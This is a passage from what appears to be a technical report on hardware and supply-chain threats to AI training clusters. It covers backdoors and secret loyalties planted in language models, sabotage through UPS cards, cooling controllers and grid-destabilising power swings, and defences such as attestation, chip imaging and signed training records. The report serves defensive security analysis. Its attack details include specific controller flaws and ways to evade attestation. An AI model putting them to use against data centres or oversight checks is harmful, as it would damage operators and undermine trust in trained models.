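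### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, so a backdoor planted in an early stage has to survive the later ones. The code words that Rahaman and colleagues planted in language models remained fully intact after five further passes through clean data and began to fade after ten. Banerjee and Aarne also cite Anthropic's sleeper agents research, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models whose deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training. In both cases the researchers controlled the training, so the results are better evidence of how long a backdoor lasts than of how an implant could create one.

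If a backdoor's trigger rarely appears in normal text, later training puts little pressure on the model to change the hidden behaviour, because few examples contradict it. An edit like OneFlip's depends on the exact values of a few weights, so further training would probably weaken an edit made early. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that a bit flip could become a permanent part of the saved model if it happens in the final stage of training. An isolated implant would have to detect that stage on its own.

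HAMLOCK survived fine-tuning for another reason: the altered model gives correct answers by itself, so training on more examples has no error to correct. After several attempts to remove the backdoor, the single-neuron version still worked every time, and the three-neuron version worked at least 89% of the time.

An implant that stays in the cluster can also repeat its attack after each attempt to clean the model. Rahaman and colleagues say the victim would have to clean the model on separate hardware, which they consider unrealistic for most developers because it would disrupt an efficient production process. A state might accept that disruption for its most important model.

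### Triggers, bias and loyalty

A backdoor with a simple trigger is the most realistic goal for an implant. It needs little data, leaves the model's normal behaviour almost unchanged and has worked in many experiments. If the developer offers the finished model to the public, an attacker who can't see inside the cluster can still test the backdoor by entering the trigger. But an implant acting alone would have to overcome the obstacles of format, encryption and changing code, and poisoned web pages could produce a similar result without any hardware. Hardware seems most useful in combination with poisoned data, as in AiSpy, where the module made a single image enough.

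Broad bias would be harder to create and easier to notice. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the least worrying form of subversion, because evaluators can find it by asking many questions on sensitive subjects. Their example is a model that consistently favours the Chinese Communist Party. The result with 250 documents doesn't show that so little text could produce such a bias. Almost no other training text contains a rare trigger, whereas a political message would have to outweigh a lot of normal text on the same subjects. A narrow bias, on one question that evaluators were unlikely to ask, would be closer to a trigger in how easy it is to create and how hard it is to notice.

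The most ambitious aim is a secret loyalty, in which a model works towards the attacker's goals in many situations without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the most serious long-term threat, though they judged that the models of the time lacked the necessary awareness and independence. They also doubt that an attacker could create a secret loyalty by poisoning pre-training data, because it may require more precise changes than such an indirect method allows.

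A loyalty could be easier to instil in a more capable model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias might lead a stronger one to plan and hide its behaviour. The implant would then not need to be more sophisticated. But the attacker would have to design the data for a model that did not yet exist, and could test it only on other models. An outsider would also find it much harder to confirm that the attack had worked, because a loyalty has no trigger to enter. None of the hardware experiments comes close to producing a loyalty.

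## Power, cooling and building management as sabotage routes

Accelerators need steady power and constant cooling, so an attacker who only wants to stop a training run can target the small computers that control both. An implant in one of those computers would not have to recognise a gradient or know in advance what training software would run, because closing a coolant valve has the same effect whatever the accelerators are computing. The disadvantage for the attacker is that operators would notice servers switching off, but might not notice altered weights.

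### Backup power and distribution

*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the stages by which electricity reaches a GPU. Grid power passes through a transformer into an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over if the grid fails. Power distribution units then divide the supply among the racks, and power supplies near the servers convert it to the direct current that GPUs use. Large data centres normally have two complete power paths, so the servers keep running if one fails.

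A command that switches off a UPS's output cuts power to everything that depends on that UPS alone. The same command to a distribution unit would affect fewer racks. To shut down servers with two supply paths, an attacker would have to interrupt both, which is easier if the operator bought the same controllers for each. An implant could also stop the batteries or a backup generator from taking over when the grid fails, and the operator might not discover this until a power cut or a test.

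Many UPS units have no network connection until the owner buys a communication card, which lets staff monitor the unit and change its settings from a browser. Claroty's *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment* (2026), a press release dated 9 June, announced flaws in such cards from Vertiv, a major UPS maker, and in a cooling controller from Trane. Claroty, whose research group Team82 found the flaws, sells security products for industrial and building equipment.

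Claroty's *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers* covers two Vertiv cards, the Liebert RDU101 and the Liebert IS-UNITY-DP. The cards' web server classified each request by searching for certain words anywhere in it, so an attacker could make a request look like one that needed no login and still reach a protected function. Claroty's Team82 used this flaw to load a new configuration onto an IS-UNITY-DP card and logged in with a password it had chosen. A second flaw could let an attacker run code on the card.

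Someone with this access could switch off the UPS's output. Claroty writes that it was able to shut off connected devices, but it tested the card on a laboratory power supply, without a UPS. The test therefore demonstrated control of the card, and the power cut is a reasonable inference from the card's functions.

The flaws were public by 20 May 2025, when CISA first published its advisory *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY*, which listed the fixes and reported no known exploitation. The flaws affect RDU101 versions 1.9.0.0 and earlier, for which Vertiv recommends updating to 1.9.1.2_0000001, and IS-UNITY versions 8.4.1.0 and earlier, for which it recommends 8.4.3.1_00160. An operator who updates every server could still overlook a card inside a battery cabinet.

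### Liquid cooling

In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries their heat to a coolant distribution unit, which pumps the coolant around the loop and transfers the heat to the building's water. Chillers or cooling towers then release the heat outdoors. Controllers set pump speeds, valve positions and water temperatures. If a controller slows a pump or closes a valve, the heat stays in the loop.

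Take a rack that draws 120 kilowatts and has 50 kilograms of water in its loop. If the pumps keep running but the loop stops losing heat, the water warms at a rate of

P ÷ (m × c) = 120,000 ÷ (50 × 4,186) ≈ 0.57 °C per second

Here P is the power in watts, m is the mass of water in kilograms, and c is the energy in joules needed to warm one kilogram of water by 1 °C. The water would warm by 30 °C in about 52 seconds.

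The calculation assumes that all the heat goes into the water, the water mixes evenly and the rack keeps drawing full power. Pipes and metal plates would actually absorb some of the heat, and a larger loop would warm more slowly. A stopped pump would be worse for the chips than the calculation suggests, because the little water beside them would heat up long before the rest.

The rack would probably not stay at full power for 52 seconds. Accelerators reduce their clock speed when they get too hot and switch off if the temperature keeps rising. If the lower clock speed cut the rack's power to 30 kilowatts, the water would take about three and a half minutes to warm by 30 °C. Flow and temperature alarms can also shut down the rack. The rack would therefore probably switch off before its chips were ruined. To destroy the chips, an attacker would also have to disable their built-in temperature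 protection, which would normally mean compromising the GPU or its firmware.

Leak detection gives an attacker another way to stop a rack. Nvidia's *Leak Detection* describes several fail-safes against leaks in its liquid-cooled GB200 systems. According to Nvidia's guide to its Mission Control management software, the BMC in these systems and the newer GB300 detects leaks inside each server or switch tray, and the customer's building management system (BMS) detects leaks at the rack level. Mission Control combines the two and can coordinate power control and the response to a leak.

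An implant in either system might therefore report a false leak and cause the management software to switch off healthy servers. Staff would find no water, but it would be hard for them to ignore the next alarm. An implant could also hide a real leak, but only if one occurred. Nobody has publicly demonstrated either attack. The effect of a false alarm would depend on how the operator had set up the automatic response.

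### Air handling and the Trane controller

Liquid-cooled racks usually still need air to cool some of their parts, such as drives and power supplies. The BMS controls the fans, the dampers that direct the air, and the valves that supply chilled water. Suppose that a rack releases 20 kilowatts into 100 cubic metres of air, which weighs about 120 kilograms, and that the air handling stops. Ignoring the heat that walls and equipment absorb, the air would warm by

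20,000 ÷ (120 × 1,005) ≈ 0.17 °C per second

or about 10 °C per minute.

A saboteur could also raise the temperature by only a few degrees. If this slowed the accelerators in a single row, it would delay the whole cluster without switching anything off. An operator who compared temperatures with step times would probably find the cause, provided the temperature readings didn't come from the compromised controller.

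The Trane Tracer SC+ controls heating, ventilation and air conditioning in data centres and other buildings. Claroty's *Turning Up the Heat* describes five flaws in it. The most serious can be exploited only when a remote diagnostic service for Trane's staff is turned on, and that service is off by default.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-28252 | Take full control of the controller | Someone has switched on the diagnostic service |
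| CVE-2026-28253 | Crash the main server program | Network access |
| CVE-2026-28254 | Read system details and communicate with attached devices without a login | Network access |
| CVE-2026-28255 | Recover login details for Trane's remote services, which are the same on every controller | Access to the controller's files |
| CVE-2026-28256 | Decrypt settings and backups with keys stored on the controller | Access to the controller's files |

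Users of the diagnostic service had to answer a random challenge, but calculating the answer did not require a secret, so anyone who had worked out the method could log in.

CVE-2026-28254 may be more useful to a saboteur if the target has left the diagnostic service off. Claroty says the vulnerability could let someone map the building's control network and manipulate or disrupt the cooling. Claroty's Team82 analysed the controller's software but did not overheat any servers, so the physical effect is again an inference.

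Claroty gives the last affected version as 5.20.1362 in one place and 6.2 in another, so operators should treat any version before 6.3 as vulnerable. Trane released version 6.3 on 1 March 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-28255* records that Trane addressed the shared login details differently, by strengthening the security of its own cloud service.

### Vendor connections around an isolated cluster

The air gap may cover only the training network. Outside companies often maintain the power and cooling equipment, and reading its sensors remotely lets them work faster. Trane's Tracer SC+ has a cloud service and remote diagnostics for this kind of work. In a 2026 brochure, Trane also advertises cloud connectivity for data-centre cooling, with encrypted communication and continuous monitoring. The brochure shows that such connections are on sale, but it doesn't show how many AI companies use them.

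UPS cards connect to wider monitoring systems. Inverters convert direct current from batteries and solar panels into alternating current, and manufacturers build them to allow remote updates and maintenance. Cooling controllers, UPS units, batteries and on-site solar equipment are therefore the systems most likely to keep an outside connection, and an attacker who can use that connection may not need an implant.

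Operators have to weigh the efficiency of a system like Mission Control against the risk of connecting the building management system (BMS) to the software that manages the servers. If the BMS also connects to a vendor's cloud, the cluster is no longer fully air-gapped, and an implant in a server may be able to send data out through the BMS. A one-way hardware link into the cluster would let coolant-leak alarms in and keep stolen weights from leaving by that route, but it would also let in false alarms.

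The simplest solution would be to disconnect the power and cooling systems from every outside network and have on-site staff monitor them. This costs more and still leaves any implants in place.

### Power swings from synchronised training

Training makes the power demand of a whole cluster rise and fall together. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia (2025) explain why in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, using measurements from large training jobs. While GPUs compute, they draw close to their maximum rated power. While they exchange gradients or save a checkpoint, most of their arithmetic units are unused, and their power can fall almost to idle level. Because all the GPUs wait for each other, their power drops at nearly the same moment.

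An Nvidia H100's power can drop by 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. The swing is

50,000 × (700 − 140) watts = 28 megawatts

and it recurs with every training step.

A regular swing in power demand is harder on the grid than a single drop of the same size, because power systems have natural frequencies at which small repeated changes build up into large oscillations. Choukse and colleagues give three ranges of these frequencies. Below about 1 hertz (cycle per second), whole regions of a grid can oscillate against each other. Between 1 and 2.5 hertz, neighbouring generators can oscillate against each other. From about 7 hertz upwards, the shafts of large turbines can twist back and forth until the metal weakens.

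In the training job they measured, most of the swing's energy was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, which overlaps with the two lower ranges. They also warn of broken turbine shafts, but by their figures that danger begins at higher frequencies, where the job's swings were weaker.

The slower oscillations have an accidental precedent. In January 2019 a faulty generating unit in Florida set off swings of about 200 megawatts, which ended only when operators took the unit out of service. The swings caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues point out that a large training job could produce bigger ones.

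Operators therefore smooth the demand. Choukse and colleagues built software called Firefly that gives GPUs extra calculations whenever their activity falls, which slows the main job by less than 5%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a similar program completely removed the training pulses from a cluster of GB200 GPUs. The GB200 also has built-in smoothing that can set a minimum power level of up to 90% of the rated maximum. In a simulation at that setting, the job used 10.5% more energy. Rack batteries can smooth the demand while wasting less energy.

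### Whether tampering could make the swings worse

An implant could most easily worsen the swings by turning off the smoothing. Choukse and colleagues note that a cloud provider can program the GB200's smoothing settings from outside the server's operating system. On most servers that would mean going through the BMC, so a compromised BMC might be able to change them. Their paper doesn't discuss sabotage, and nobody has publicly demonstrated such an attack.

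If the 50,000-GPU job ran on chips with a 90% power floor, demand could drop only from 35 megawatts to 31.5, a swing of 3.5 megawatts, ignoring short peaks above the rated maximum. Switching off the floor on every GPU would restore the full 28-megawatt swing, eight times as large. Switching it off on one GPU in a hundred would make almost no difference, so this attack would need widespread access, unlike a false leak alarm.

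In *Rented Oscillations*, Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who rents GPUs in a shared data centre under false identities and synchronises inefficient training jobs. In their tests, a GPU's power draw followed a commanded pattern closely up to about 2 hertz and stopped following it above about 5 hertz. With permission, they then varied the load on several processor nodes of a leading supercomputer once a second. The supply voltage in their laboratory, about a kilometre away, oscillated at the same rate, but only by 0.2 volts.

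The larger effects come from simulation. Alexakis and colleagues modelled a 420-megawatt data centre on a standard test grid. When a single job made up the centre's whole computing load, demand swung by about 244 megawatts, or 58% of the average. At an unfavourable frequency, the swings pushed the generators' stabilising controls to their limits, and one generator oscillated about nine times as strongly as a simpler model predicted. The researchers had reduced that generator's inertia to make the effect clearer. The simulated grid kept oscillating but did not collapse. In a real grid, such oscillations could lead operators to cut a generator's output or cause the generator to disconnect.

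An attacker who uses separate jobs has to synchronise them, whereas a large training cluster is already synchronised. An implant could at most make the cluster's power swings larger or change their frequency, for example by delaying each training step. The swings would do serious damage only if they matched a weakness of the local grid, such as a resonant frequency. Choukse and colleagues ask utilities to share their resonance data openly, which suggests that even data-centre operators often lack it.

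Researchers disagree about whether much faster changes in GPU power can disrupt a grid. Ji and colleagues varied GPU power at up to 6,000 hertz. In their simulation of a 1-megawatt local grid that got 90% of its power from sources such as solar panels, 1,000 perfectly synchronised GPUs distorted the current by 46.8% and made the grid unstable. Alexakis and colleagues argue that a data centre's own power electronics largely absorb such fast changes before they reach the wider grid. Both could be right, since Ji and colleagues studied a small local grid and Alexakis and colleagues studied a transmission network.

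Even a successful attack would probably end in a shutdown. Choukse and colleagues recommend a system that monitors for dangerous frequencies, first limits the GPUs' power and then disconnects equipment if necessary. This would protect the grid, but the saboteur would still stop the training run.

### Undocumented radios in power inverters

On 14 May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found unexplained communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. In the version TechCentral published, two unnamed people said the experts had found the devices while taking apart grid-connected equipment to check its security. One of them said undocumented devices, including cellular radios, had also turned up in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months.

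Utilities use firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China, but both sources said such radios could bypass them. An air-gapped data centre could also be exposed, because its batteries and solar equipment may stand outdoors, beyond the radio shielding around the servers. Someone with access to a radio in that equipment might be able to switch it off at a chosen moment.

The evidence is thin. The sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. The US government had not publicly acknowledged the discoveries. The Department of Energy told Reuters that manufacturers often fail to document what their products can do, and that such functions "may not have malicious intent". For example, a manufacturer might use the same circuit board in several products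 and leave an unused radio on some of them.

The solar industry publication pv magazine said it could not verify a Reuters report of hidden radios in Chinese-made inverters in the US (*Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters*, 2025). Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the report "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and credible named sources. The report does not mention data centres or describe an attack through one of the radios. It is a good reason to take power equipment apart before installing it, but weak evidence that anyone has planted implants in such equipment.

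### Lost time, damaged equipment and corrupted results

Lost time is the best-supported harm from an attack on power or cooling. Servers stop without electricity and switch off when they overheat, so the attacker needs only to interrupt the supply. The size of the loss depends on how long the site stays down. For a run like Meta's training of Llama 3, with 16,384 GPUs over 54 days, the losses would be:

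| Time out of service | GPU-hours lost | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16,384 | 0.08% |
| 1 day | 393,216 | 1.9% |
| 2 weeks | 5.5 million | 26% |

Meta's training run finished despite hundreds of interruptions, so one more clean interruption of an hour or two would hardly matter. A site-wide outage would take longer to recover from than a failed server, because staff would have to restart the cooling first and then bring the servers back in stages. They might also delay the restart until they knew the cause.

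According to TechRadar's *A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption*, data-centre downtime often costs hundreds of thousands of dollars per hour. This figure is general but plausible for a large AI site. At an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, a site with 471,000 accelerators would lose about $940,000 of computing time every hour. To delay a rival by months, a state would still need to cause repeated outages or lasting damage.

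Damage to equipment is possible, but the evidence for it is weaker. Stuxnet is evidence that malicious code in a controller can be designed to wear out machinery, and a hidden coolant leak or a wrong voltage could ruin servers. But attackers would have to defeat protections against such damage, some of them in separate devices. The Claroty research demonstrated access to controllers and flaws in their software, but it did not show hardware being destroyed. If an attack destroyed large transformers or cooling units, the delay could be long because manufacturers often build them to order.

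The evidence is weakest for sabotage that corrupts results. Excess heat or unstable voltage could in principle cause silent data corruption. An attacker would have to make conditions bad enough to cause errors but not bad enough to trigger a shutdown, and a building controller gives only crude control for keeping thousands of chips in that narrow range. No public experiment has altered a model this way.

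## Checking hardware and firmware for tampering

An operator can look for tampering by having each device report which firmware it runs, or by physically examining the equipment. Automatic reports can cover every server every day, but they depend on the device to report accurately. Physical examination avoids that problem, but it is slow, and the most thorough kind destroys the part.

### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

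Secure boot stops a device from starting firmware that its manufacturer has not signed. Permanent code in the chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, and each piece then checks the next, as on the BlueField-3. If a signature is invalid, the device stops.

Measured boot records what runs instead of blocking it. Before each piece of firmware starts, the device combines its hash with the contents of a protected register:

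new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece)

Software can add to this register but can't set it to a value of its choice, and only a restart clears it. Malicious firmware therefore can't erase the measurement the device took before running it.

In attestation, the device sends the result to another computer, called the verifier. The verifier first sends the device a random number. The device signs that number together with its measurements, using a private key stored in its hardware. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected ones. The random number prevents an implant from replaying an old, clean report.

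### What these checks miss

Firmware that an attacker altered before the vendor signed it will pass all three checks. The measurements match because the vendor computed its list of expected values from the altered version. To catch this, someone outside the vendor has to read the source code, compile it and confirm that the result matches the signed file. That requires the vendor to share its code, but firmware for AI accelerators is mostly closed-source.

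An attacker can fake a device's reports by compromising its root of trust or stealing its private key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss key theft for chips that would attest to their location. They add that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

Attestation covers only the firmware that the device measures, so it would not detect an extra chip soldered to the board or extra circuits inside the accelerator, such as those in HAMLOCK. Simple parts such as fan controllers may have no attestation.

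The reports also describe the device as it was at startup, so they miss any changes a malicious network card or DPU later makes to code in memory. During a training run, a server may go for weeks without restarting.

### X-rays and electrical tests

Thiergart and colleagues suggest inspecting critical parts with X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. An X-ray of a circuit board shows the metal tracks, the solder joints and any parts hidden under other components. An inspector can compare it with an X-ray of a trusted board to look for extra chips. Altered firmware would not show up, because a flash chip looks the same whatever it stores.

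X-rays are less useful for examining the inside of a chip. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) explains that three-dimensional X-ray imaging in enough detail has so far required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Infrared imaging also leaves the chip intact but shows less detail.

Electrical tests compare a device's power use, timing and responses with those of a trusted one. They are cheap enough to use routinely, as Dorschel and colleagues recommend. But a malicious circuit that stays inactive until a rare trigger occurs can pass every practical test. A very small added chip might also use so little power that the difference is smaller than the normal variation between boards.

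These comparisons need a trusted reference. If the operator takes its reference board from the same altered production run, the boards will match. This is how the problem FitzPatrick raised about known-good servers arises in practice.

### Finding altered chips with an electron microscope

The most direct way to check a chip is to take it apart and compare it with its design. Endres Puschner and colleagues did this in 2023 with four chips of different generations. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they prepared the chips with chemicals and mechanical tools, took several thousand electron microscope images, and used software to compare the images with the design files.

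The researchers altered the design files because they could not alter the finished chips, then searched for differences between the files and the chips without knowing where the changes were. They found 37 of the 40 changes. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells (the small ready-made circuits that make up a chip's logic), or about one per 3,000 cells. All three missed changes were on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres.

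Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images with a new method. It locates the vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and compares their pattern with the usual pattern for each type of cell. The table covers the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another.

| Chip generation | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
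| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found every change, but the test was easier than a real attack would be, because the 2023 team had not chosen replacements that looked like the originals. Dorschel and colleagues searched for pairs of cells that do different jobs but have the same pattern of vias. They found five such pairs in the 28-nanometre chip, one each in the 90- and 40-nanometre chips, and none in the 65-nanometre chip, though some of its pairs came close. Most of the similar pairs were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it.

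They then showed how an attacker could use these pairs to alter a design for a small processor. Replacing two cells at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, made the circuit that checks a program's permissions approve every request, so any program could read protected memory. The researchers tested this in simulation and did not manufacture the altered processor. The change would become obvious once a program tried something forbidden and succeeded, so a stealthier version would need a trigger and many more replacements.

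Better microscopes would not fully solve this problem, because the cells look alike. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as features shrink, although they had data from only one 28-nanometre chip. Current AI accelerators have much smaller features and far more cells. In a chip with a billion cells, one false alarm per 3,000 cells would mean more than 300,000 places to check by hand.

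A chip designer can avoid using the pairs of cells that are most easily mistaken for each other. Excluding the nine cell types involved from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert those cells, but they would no longer resemble anything in the design. A company that only buys accelerators can't make this change, and it normally doesn't have the design files needed for the comparison either.

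The study also assumes that the design contained nothing malicious when it left the designer. Comparing an image with the design would not detect malicious features that were already in it.

### What a sample can establish

Because imaging destroys the chip, an operator can use it only on a sample. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 boards are altered and an inspector examines 1% of the boards at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one altered board is

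1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The result depends heavily on how many boards the attacker altered:

| Altered boards among 100,000 | Chance that 1,000 random boards include one | Boards to examine for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 25,900 |
| 100 | 63% | 2,950 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 300 |

These figures hold only if the inspector always recognises an altered board. If the inspection works only half the time, as the 2023 method did on the 28-nanometre replacements, the 63% falls to 39%. If the inspection can't detect the attacker's change at all, a larger sample won't help.

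False alarms add to the work of checking. If one board in 1,000 has been altered, and a quick test detects it but also wrongly flags 1% of normal boards, a sample of 1,000 will produce about ten false alarms and one altered board. Someone then has to examine all eleven more closely. Imaging that destroys the part would cost $30 million for 1,000 accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each, so most operators would use it only on parts that had already failed a cheaper test.

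If a perfect inspection of 1,000 boards finds nothing, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 300 of the cluster's 100,000 boards are altered. This is useful against an attack that needs most of the cluster, such as adding the same small error to every gradient, but it gives little assurance against an attack that needs only one machine, such as substituting training data.

The operator should choose the sample after delivery, because a supplier who chose it could leave out the altered boards. It also makes sense to check a larger share of the riskier deliveries, such as crates that arrived late or spares ordered for a known training run. Once inspectors had confirmed one case of tampering, they would know what to look for in the rest and might be able to check for it with a quick test.

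### What the SL5 draft asks for

Most of the supplier rules in the SL5 draft come from existing US government guidance. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that operators keep an inventory of suppliers, ranked by how critical their products are, and assess those suppliers continuously. They also recommend that operators apply the main contract's security terms to subcontractors and investigate suppliers several tiers up the supply chain. For critical parts with an unacceptable supply risk, the draft recommends custom development in which the operator keeps the source code, build scripts and tests.

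The requirements for accelerators are more specific:

- A built-in root of trust, with an identity key that the manufacturer embeds during production.
- Firmware checks that reject anything the manufacturer hasn't signed, even if the request comes from someone with full control of the server.
- Memory isolation that the accelerator controls, so that the server can't override it.
- Encryption of data before it leaves the accelerator, including data sent directly to other accelerators.
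- Protection against physical tampering, which may include erasing secrets when the chip detects an intrusion.
- Signature checks on the programs that run on the accelerator, as well as on its firmware.

Together, these measures would block several of the attacks described in earlier sections. A compromised network card would receive only encrypted gradients, and if the encryption also detected changes, the card could not alter them unnoticed. A DPU could not rewrite weights in the accelerator's memory.

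Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, so the accelerator can't enforce them alone. Commercial vendors also don't claim to protect against physical attacks, which is a serious omission if someone could get at the hardware while it is being shipped to the cluster.

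Current products also don't stop an attacker who controls the server from combining permitted operations to leak data. The draft mentions two possible solutions. One is used in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware checks that tasks run in an approved order. The other is to allow only larger, combined programs that someone has already verified, which may be harder to build. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either approach is practical for real training and whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

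The draft relies mainly on contracts, screening and assessment of the supplier to defend against malicious firmware with a valid signature. These measures are weaker than a technical check.

### Standards and their status

None of the main public documents yet requires a private AI company to build a cluster this way. NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's analysis as an initial public draft on 27 July 2026 and accepted comments until 25 September. The draft offers basic recommendations and is meant as groundwork for later guidelines.

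*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, says the NIST draft covers threats to firmware integrity and discusses hardware roots of trust and confidential computing as safeguards. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but Wiley Rein thinks its content could later enter government contracts, as happened with earlier NIST publications. The firm advises companies that want to influence such rules, so it has some incentive to emphasise their importance.

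The industry has moved faster on individual devices. The Open Compute Project, a group that develops shared standards for data-centre hardware, released version 1.0 of its S.O.L.I.D. requirements in January 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* lists several that bear on implants:

- A root of trust must measure the firmware and make the measurements available for attestation.
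- Devices must refuse to go back to older firmware. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall a signed version with a known flaw.
- Firmware signatures must use methods designed to withstand future quantum computers.
- Roots of trust must resist attempts to extract secrets through power use or to cause errors deliberately.

The last requirement is in a category that covers servers, accelerators and switches. Semiconductor Engineering doesn't list that category for ordinary network cards or drives, although the general firmware rules apply to them. This is a weak point in a training cluster because those parts handle gradients, training data and checkpoints.

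S.O.L.I.D. works together with S.A.F.E., a programme from 2023 in which approved outside reviewers examine a device's hardware and firmware and publish a report. This is one of the few ways to catch malicious code before a vendor signs it. An operator would still have to confirm that the firmware it received is the version the reviewer examined. If a device fails one of the requirements, the reviewer records whether it is secure anyway. The article promotes a review service sold by the test equipment company Keysight, so its prediction that the two schemes will become the default for large buyers deserves some caution.

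### Firmware fixes behind an air gap

An air gap blocks internet attacks on firmware, but it slows fixes. On a connected network, an administrator can install an update soon after the vendor releases it. In an isolated cluster, staff have to download it elsewhere, check and test it, carry it in, and wait for a pause in training. If the first fix is incomplete, as happened repeatedly with Supermicro's BMCs, they have to repeat the whole process.

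Pausing the whole cluster for four hours a month would take up only about 0.6% of its time. Testing probably causes more of the delay, and rushing it would increase the risk of bringing in malicious code.

Isolation also changes which fixes are urgent. Flaws that require an outside connection can usually wait longer than those that let one server take over its neighbours or let altered firmware pass a signature check, which an implant or an insider could already be in a position to use. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends that operators define update practices to suit the sensitivity of their environment, and prioritising fixes in this way would be one such practice.

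For attestation, some vendors run online services that check a device's report against current lists of expected measurements and revoked keys. An isolated cluster can't contact these services, so the operator has to run its own verifier and bring in the lists by hand. If a vendor revokes a stolen signing key, the cluster will keep accepting that key until the next delivery, which could take up to seven days if deliveries are weekly.

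If the verifier runs locally, an attacker who breaks into the vendor's service can't immediately change what the cluster accepts. But the verifier then becomes an attractive target. If it runs on the same model of server as the rest of the cluster, one implant design could compromise both the verifier and the devices it checks. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous checking and for logs that reveal any later alteration, which would make it harder for an implant to hide a failed check.

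### Buying from more than one supplier

Using two suppliers works well when either product can protect the system alone, as with the paired encryption devices between SL5 sites. If each product has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are compromised is 0.25%.

If an operator buys half of a cluster's accelerators from each of two suppliers, both halves contribute to the same model, so tampering by either supplier can affect it. If each supplier has a 5% chance of being compromised, using both raises the chance that at least one is compromised to about 10%. However, a hidden command to shut down one supplier's chips would leave the other half running, and the operator could use one half to check the other's calculations.

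The few companies that make accelerators for the largest training runs each have their own software. Guo and Tomlinson list CUDA for Nvidia's chips and ROCm for AMD's. A developer who used both brands would have to make its training programs run well on two systems. Different brands may also share a chip factory, a memory supplier or a contract manufacturer, and an attacker at the shared company could reach both brands' hardware.

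Diversity is easier to achieve for drives, power supplies and network cards because more companies make them. But each additional model adds firmware to review, expected measurements to maintain and updates to carry across the air gap.

Some AI companies design their own accelerators, as Google does with its TPUs. They still depend on a chip factory, but they have the design files, so they can compare finished chips with the design. They can also exclude cells that look alike and decide before production which security features to include. A buyer of standard accelerators has to negotiate for each of these.

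## Checking that a training run was not altered

An operator who can't verify every device can still check the devices' work. A gradient altered by a network card is wrong even if the card's attestation report looks normal. The operator can check a run's input data, its arithmetic and the resulting model.

### Signed data and checkpoints

Before training, the operator can compute a hash of every document in the approved data set and sign the list on a computer outside the cluster. When a server later reads a document, it computes the hash again and compares it with the one on the signed list. For a large data set, the operator can use a Merkle tree, which repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash remains to sign. To check one document out of a billion, a server needs about 30 other hashes, or roughly a kilobyte.

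This check catches a drive controller or DPU that substitutes poisoned documents after the operator has signed the list. If the operator also signs the order of the batches, the check catches the reordering attacks that Shumailov and colleagues described, which use only genuine examples. It doesn't catch documents poisoned before the operator signed the list. A network card could also alter a batch between the server that checks it and the accelerator that uses it, so the check should happen as late as possible.

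Signed checkpoints reveal changes made in storage, but not changes made during training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a record of the training steps between checkpoints. For each step, the record contains a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state (mainly the running averages of past gradients) before and after the update. Each entry is signed and includes a hash of the previous entry, so nobody can rewrite an early step without breaking the hash chain.

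The software fingerprints the weights by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower random matrix and hashing the result. Changing only a few weights would almost certainly change the fingerprint, so if an edit like OneFlip's were made between two steps, the fingerprint at the start of the second step should not match the one at the end of the first. Liu and Sharma tested the fingerprint against changes made in software, not against a hardware attack.

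The programme NIST (2026) published for a July meeting on AI data centres lists a talk by RAND's Erich Devendorf called "Integrity First: Receipts Not Vibes". The title suggests a preference for records over trust.

### Monitoring the loss and the gradients

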